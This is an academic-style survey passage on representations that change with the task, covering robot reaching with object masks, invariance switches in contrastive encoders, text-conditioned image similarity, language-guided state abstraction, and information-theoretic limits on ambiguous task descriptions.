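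In simulation, two kinds of robot arm learned to reach everyday objects on a table. When a mask specified the target, they came within 10 centimetres of it in 99.9% of trials, both for the 15 objects used in training and for five new ones. Giving them the target's exact position worked almost as well, at about 99%. They learned poorly when given a close-up image of the target, a CLIP embedding of its name or an arbitrary label for each object. The mask has the right invariances for this family of tasks, because reaching a banana and reaching a donut require the same behaviour once the robot knows where the object is.

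The mask can also replace the distance in the reward. The box looks larger in the image from a camera near the gripper as the arm approaches, so Shahriar and colleagues rewarded the robot for the share of the image that the box covers. For picking objects up, they counted the mask only if it lay between the gripper's fingers. Nine of eleven training runs reached a success rate above 90%, compared with two of eleven for robots that used exact positions and distances. The distance reward gave the arm no incentive to line up its fingers with the object, and in the failed runs the arm hovered nearby without grasping.

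A reward based on masks is only as reliable as the detector. A real robot arm learned to reach its targets when the detector was Detic. It failed with Grounding DINO because that detector often marked things that weren't the target, and the robot tried to collect reward from these false detections. The mask also doesn't distinguish between the parts of an object. Shahriar and colleagues point out that a robot may need to reach for the handle of a cup instead of its middle, which it would have to learn from the camera image.

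## Representations that change with the task

The mask that guided a robot arm to bananas and donuts worked because its designers had already chosen the feature that mattered, the target's position. A more general way to handle conflicting invariances is to keep detailed information about the state and use a description of the task to select what to ignore. The encoder then maps the state s and the description t to a code φ(s, t). It can merge all the colours of mug for the shelf question and all the locations for the colour question. In this section, a task is a question about the state or a goal to reach, and its description may be a row of switches, some examples, a sentence or a reward.

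### Switches for each invariance

A designer can build a code from separate parts, each with its own invariance, as in LooC and in Ericsson and Gouk's fused code. *Amortised Invariance Learning for Contrastive Self-Supervision* (Chavhan, Gouk and colleagues, 2023) quotes an accuracy of 39.6% for LooC on photographs of 200 bird species, against 32.2% for an ordinary MoCo encoder. But the readout receives all the parts at once, so it still has to learn from labels which ones to use.

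Chavhan and colleagues instead train one encoder that has a switch for each kind of alteration:

1. Set the switches at random, with 1 for invariance and 0 for sensitivity.
2. Make two copies of each photograph and alter them only in the ways that are switched on.
3. Train the encoder on these copies as in ordinary contrastive learning, with the switch settings as an extra input. In one version, a second network computes the encoder's weights from the settings.
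4. For a new task, freeze the networks and fit the readout and the switch settings together on labelled examples.

Over ten tasks, this encoder averaged 72.7, compared with 67.8 for MoCo and 71.5 for a MoCo encoder fine-tuned on each task for the same length of time. The largest gain was on facial landmarks in CelebA, where the score rose from 61.0 to 82.0. In a related version with two switches, the recognition tasks ended up with strong invariance, especially to spatial changes, and the landmark and pose tasks with weaker invariance. The advantage over fine-tuning didn't hold with a transformer encoder, where fine-tuning scored slightly higher, at 74.1 against 73.7.

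The switches cover only the alterations the designers thought of. Most tests used two groups of alterations, and another used five single alterations. If the designers left out changes to the wall picture, no switch can make the encoder ignore the picture.

### Inferring the invariances from examples

*In-Context Symmetries* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the switches with examples of what matters. Each example is a pair of images with the parameters of a change between them, such as the angle of a rotation. The images may differ in other ways too, but the example gives no parameters for those differences. An encoder turns each image into a code, and a transformer then adapts the codes to the examples without changing any weights. The transformer learns to keep the codes sensitive to changes whose parameters it receives and to ignore the rest.

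The table shows how well a readout could recover rotation and colour from the adapted codes of rendered objects, as R².

| Examples shown | Rotation | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Rotations | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Colour changes | 0.34 | 0.99 |

The same network can therefore move towards either of two opposite invariances. The shift is only partial for rotation, since an R² of 0.34 means that much of the rotation information is still easy to read, and the low value for colour doesn't prove that the colour information is gone. The flexible network was also less accurate, recognising the object's category in 80.4% of cases, compared with 85.3% for the contrastive method SimCLR. It also needed an extra training objective, which was to predict the changes. Without that objective, it became invariant to all of them, whatever examples it was given.

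### Similar in the respect that someone names

Text-conditioned similarity addresses Goodman's objection by taking as input the respect in which things should be similar. The usual benchmark is GeneCIS, which Vaze and colleagues introduced in 2023. A system receives an image and a short condition, and has to find the matching image in a set of candidates. The condition specifies an attribute or object to focus on or change. In an example from *MagicLens* (2024), the condition is "car" and the right answer shows a similar scene with cars added.

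*Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models* (2025) obtains such a code without training, by prompting a model that handles both images and text to describe the named aspect of the picture in one word. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) trains a similarity measure that takes the aspect as text, such as "background scene" or "artistic medium". On the two GeneCIS tasks that specify a focus, this measure does about as well as a method tuned on the benchmark.

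Scores on GeneCIS are still low. *Decoupling Endpoint and Semantic Transition Learning for Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval* (2026) compares methods built on the same small CLIP encoder. Three earlier methods, from 2023 to 2025, ranked the right image first in 14.4%, 15.9% and 16.3% of searches on average. The newest of the three led on three of the four kinds of condition but fell behind on focusing on an object, with 13.2% against 14.6%. The paper's new method has the highest average but doesn't lead on every kind either. *Preserve-and-Compose Training for Composed Image Retrieval* (2026) lists a published average of 16.7% for another recent method. As a baseline, searching with CLIP's code for the condition alone, without the query image, put the right image first 10.2% of the time on one of the tasks. A person can name the condition in a word or two, but these systems don't yet make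 good use of it. The scores don't show whether the codes lack the relevant detail or the condition fails to pick it out.

Users who can't describe the kind of similarity they want can show it with examples. In *Revisiting Relevance Feedback for CLIP-based Interactive Image Retrieval* (2024), the user marks search results as relevant or not, and the system adapts its similarity measure. With 50 images marked, the system ranked a correct image first almost as often as a text-conditioned model from the GeneCIS paper.

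### Language as a filter on the state

The same idea can be applied to the input of a robot's policy. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) start with a person's description of the task, which may be incomplete. A language model translates it into a mask that hides irrelevant features of the scene, and the robot learns from a few demonstrations using only the remaining features. In simulated tasks, the abstractions were similar to those people designed by hand and took a fraction of the time to make. They also made the policies more robust when an irrelevant feature happened to correlate with the right action in the demonstrations.

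Two people can give the same instruction but want different things. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) therefore bases the state representation on a hidden preference as well as the instruction. If a person's behaviour changes in a way the instruction doesn't explain, the method uses a language model to find a preference that would explain it, such as "avoid electronics". When a robot has to fetch a mug, this preference makes a laptop's position relevant, even though the instruction doesn't mention a laptop.

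A filter of this kind could help where training data give the learner no reason to ignore something. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained eight types of agent to find an object, such as a bed, in a simulated house. They then changed the house's appearance but not the floor plan, the objects' positions or the starting points. New materials on the walls, floors and ceilings reduced average success from 94% to 66%, while new lighting reduced it only to 92%. For one agent trained from scratch, replacing the target with another object of the same type did as much harm as new surfaces, reducing success from 94% to 58%.

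These agents had only one task each, so a conflict between tasks can't explain the failures. Each had trained in a single house, where the walls never changed. All eight encode the whole image, and the walls fill much of it, so Srivastava and colleagues suggest that agents should learn where to look. They didn't test an agent that does this.

### Goal codes that depend on the current state

Most systems that pursue a goal encode it the same way whatever the agent's current state. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DAGR* that such an encoding can't mark which part of the goal still needs action. If the goal is an upright mug on the shelf and the mug is already upright, the agent only has to move it to the shelf.

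A state-dependent code can leave out distinctions between goals that a state-independent code must keep. Suppose the robot in the 3 × 3 grid has an extra action for staying put, and its task is to reach a given cell as quickly as possible and stay there. A goal code that works from every starting cell must distinguish all nine goals, because the robot has to stop in a different place for each. Once the current cell is known, the code only has to indicate one of five actions. But a code that indicates the action already contains the policy's output, so conditioning on the state moves computation from the readout into the encoder. This helps only if the encoder can learn that computation more easily.

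Lei and colleagues' method, DAGR, starts from the dual goal representation, which lists a goal's distances from other states. A small attention network compares the goal with the current state, gives extra weight to the places where they differ, and adds a correction to the goal's representation. Adjustable gates limit the size of the correction. On a standard set of simulated tasks, DAGR improved success on all but one of the coordinate-based navigation tasks and beat the other goal representations in image-based navigation. In manipulation and puzzles, it matched the original representation on some tasks and did worse on others.

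The method is named for the extra weight it gives to differences, but removing that weight lowered navigation scores by only a little under four points. Lei and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the gated correction. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit comes from marking what is unfinished and how much from additional processing of the current state.

### Changing the level of detail during learning

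Even for a fixed task, the best representation can change as the agent learns. With γ = 0.9, Rosas's bound on the error in value estimates is 10 times the sum of the learning error and the error from merging states. Suppose merging causes an error of 0.2. If the learning error is 2, the bound is 10 × 2.2 = 22, and practice can lower it a lot. Once the learning error has fallen to 0.2, the bound is 4, and even perfect learning would only lower it to 2. After that, a finer grouping of states can lower the bound more than further practice can.

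To adjust the grouping smoothly, Rosas chooses encoders that minimise

I(S̄; S) + λ I(Ā; S, A | S̄) + βΔ,

where S̄ and Ā are the codes for the state S and the action A, and Δ is the average distortion, measured by a bisimulation-type distance. Raising β buys more detail, and λ sets the price of detail about actions relative to detail about states. Compressing the two together lets the agent treat mirror-image situations alike. In Rosas's example, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left one is planted, and the left leg when the right one is.

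The reward determines which details the representation keeps, because the distances depend on it, so a new reward requires new distances. In problems small enough to list every state, Rosas heavily compressed both states and actions and still obtained near-optimal behaviour. The method hasn't been tested on camera images.

### What the description has to carry

A description can select only from the stored information. In Gupta and colleagues' system, the examples act on codes already produced by an encoder, so they can't restore a colour difference that the encoder removed. Chavhan and colleagues avoid this by processing the image again after setting the switches.

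The system also has to receive the task description, whose length depends on how many possible tasks there are. In the mug scene, if the task concerns exactly one of the four features, naming that feature takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the task may concern any subset of them, there are 16 possible subsets, and naming one takes 4 bits. An arbitrary yes-or-no question about the room takes 256 bits to describe, one for the answer in each state. If all 16 subsets are equally likely, a robot that receives only 2 bits will pick the right one at most a quarter of the time.

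Shared expectations shorten the message needed to specify which features matter. If location matters to people 90% of the time, colour 30%, orientation 10% and the picture 1%, each independently, the message's average length falls to about 1.9 bits. A language model that fills in an incomplete instruction relies on expectations like these, and it will be wrong most often about people with unusual wishes.

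When labelled examples replace a description, the method needs enough of them to choose its settings reliably. In Chavhan and colleagues' bound on the error on new data, the term for choosing among the 2ᴷ settings of K switches scales roughly as √(K/n), where n is the number of labelled examples.

### When the description fits two tasks

McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*, calculate what an ambiguous description costs. Let x be the input, y the correct answer, t the task and r its description. The cost is

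Δ = H(y | x, r) − H(y | x, t),

the extra uncertainty about the answer for someone who has the description but doesn't know the task. Even the best possible predictor has at least this much error.

A model may need to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 7 days or within 30 days, but be told only to "predict readmission". If the two tasks are equally likely and the patient is certain to return on day 20, the correct answer is no for 7 days and yes for 30, so the best the model can do is predict 50%. Not knowing the task then adds 1 bit to its expected log loss. If the patient instead has a 10% chance of returning within 7 days and a 20% chance within 30, the best single prediction is 15%, which adds only about 0.014 bits. The harm from ambiguity therefore depends on how much the correct predictions for the possible tasks differ in each case.

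The result rests on several assumptions:

- Inputs, tasks and answers have a joint probability distribution.
- The loss is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise the expected loss.
- Once the task is fixed, the description doesn't depend on the input or the answer.
- The model receives the description only once.

People often violate the third assumption, for instance by pointing at an object in the scene. The fourth does not apply to a model that generates a follow-up question. McDermott and colleagues show that adding an independent second description never increases the cost.

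*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) derives a related limit for models that receive their task as a prompt. To illustrate the idea with the mug, "Is the mug on the shelf?" and "Is the mug red?" have opposite answers in 3/8 of the states. A predictor that can't tell which question was asked can do no better than even odds in those states, so it loses 3/8 of a bit on average, however much data it has seen.

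Their theorem covers K equally likely tasks. It assumes that whenever one predictor serves any two of them, its average error on the pair is at least δ. It also assumes that at most B bits about which task is meant survive the prompt and the model's own processing of it. If a task comes from this set with probability α, the error is at least

αδ (1 − (B + 1)/log₂ K),

or zero if that is negative. More data or a larger model doesn't lower this floor unless it raises B.

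The theorem's lower bound on error can be very small, however. In the mug scene, two of the 16 goals disagree about only one state in 256, so δ is 1/256 of a bit. With B = 2 and α = 1, the theorem guarantees an error of at least 1/1,024 of a bit. With B = 3 it gives no positive lower bound, although 3 bits can't distinguish 16 goals. Mguni and colleagues conclude that language models are not universal problem solvers through prompting alone. That follows for some families of tasks, but the theorem doesn't show that ordinary requests come from such a family. A longer prompt can also carry more information, as long as the model retains it.

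In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained a network to name an object's class by number, and added 10 to the correct number whenever the examples it was given showed rotations. Without examples, the input didn't indicate which numbering applied. No answer is right under both, so the two accuracies couldn't total more than 100%. They were 73.5% under the rotation numbering and 8.9% under the other. With the shortest set of examples tested, accuracy was over 82% under each.

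### One representation or many

Whether φ(s, t) is a single representation depends on what counts as its input. McDermott and colleagues treat the task as part of the input, so their model is one function of the pair (s, t). On that view, the only problem is to answer t for s, and one encoder can have exactly the right invariances for it. That encoder merges two pairs when their answers agree, so the minimal code is the answer itself. For example, a red mug on the shelf with the question "Is it on the shelf?" gets the same code as a red mug on the table with the question "Is it red?", because both answers are yes.

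If only the state counts as input, each task description selects a different encoder, and φ is a family of encoders that share weights. The claim that no single state representation suits every task then holds, because a state's representation changes with the task.

The distinction matters when the robot learns its task only after it has left the room. It must then answer from its stored code, which has to preserve the common refinement of all the questions it may face. For the three original questions about the mug, that takes 4 bits. A robot still in the room can hear the question first and store only the answer.

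Existing systems differ in whether their representations depend on the task. McDermott and colleagues describe models of hospital records that predict a patient's future without receiving the task as input. A separate program then extracts the answer from the prediction, so the prediction has to contain the information required for any later question. A language model receives the question together with the text, so it can process the text differently for each question. But it must process the text again for every new question, while a fixed code is computed only once. For a search engine with a billion images, that may be reason enough to store one code per image, even though its invariances will be wrong for some searches.
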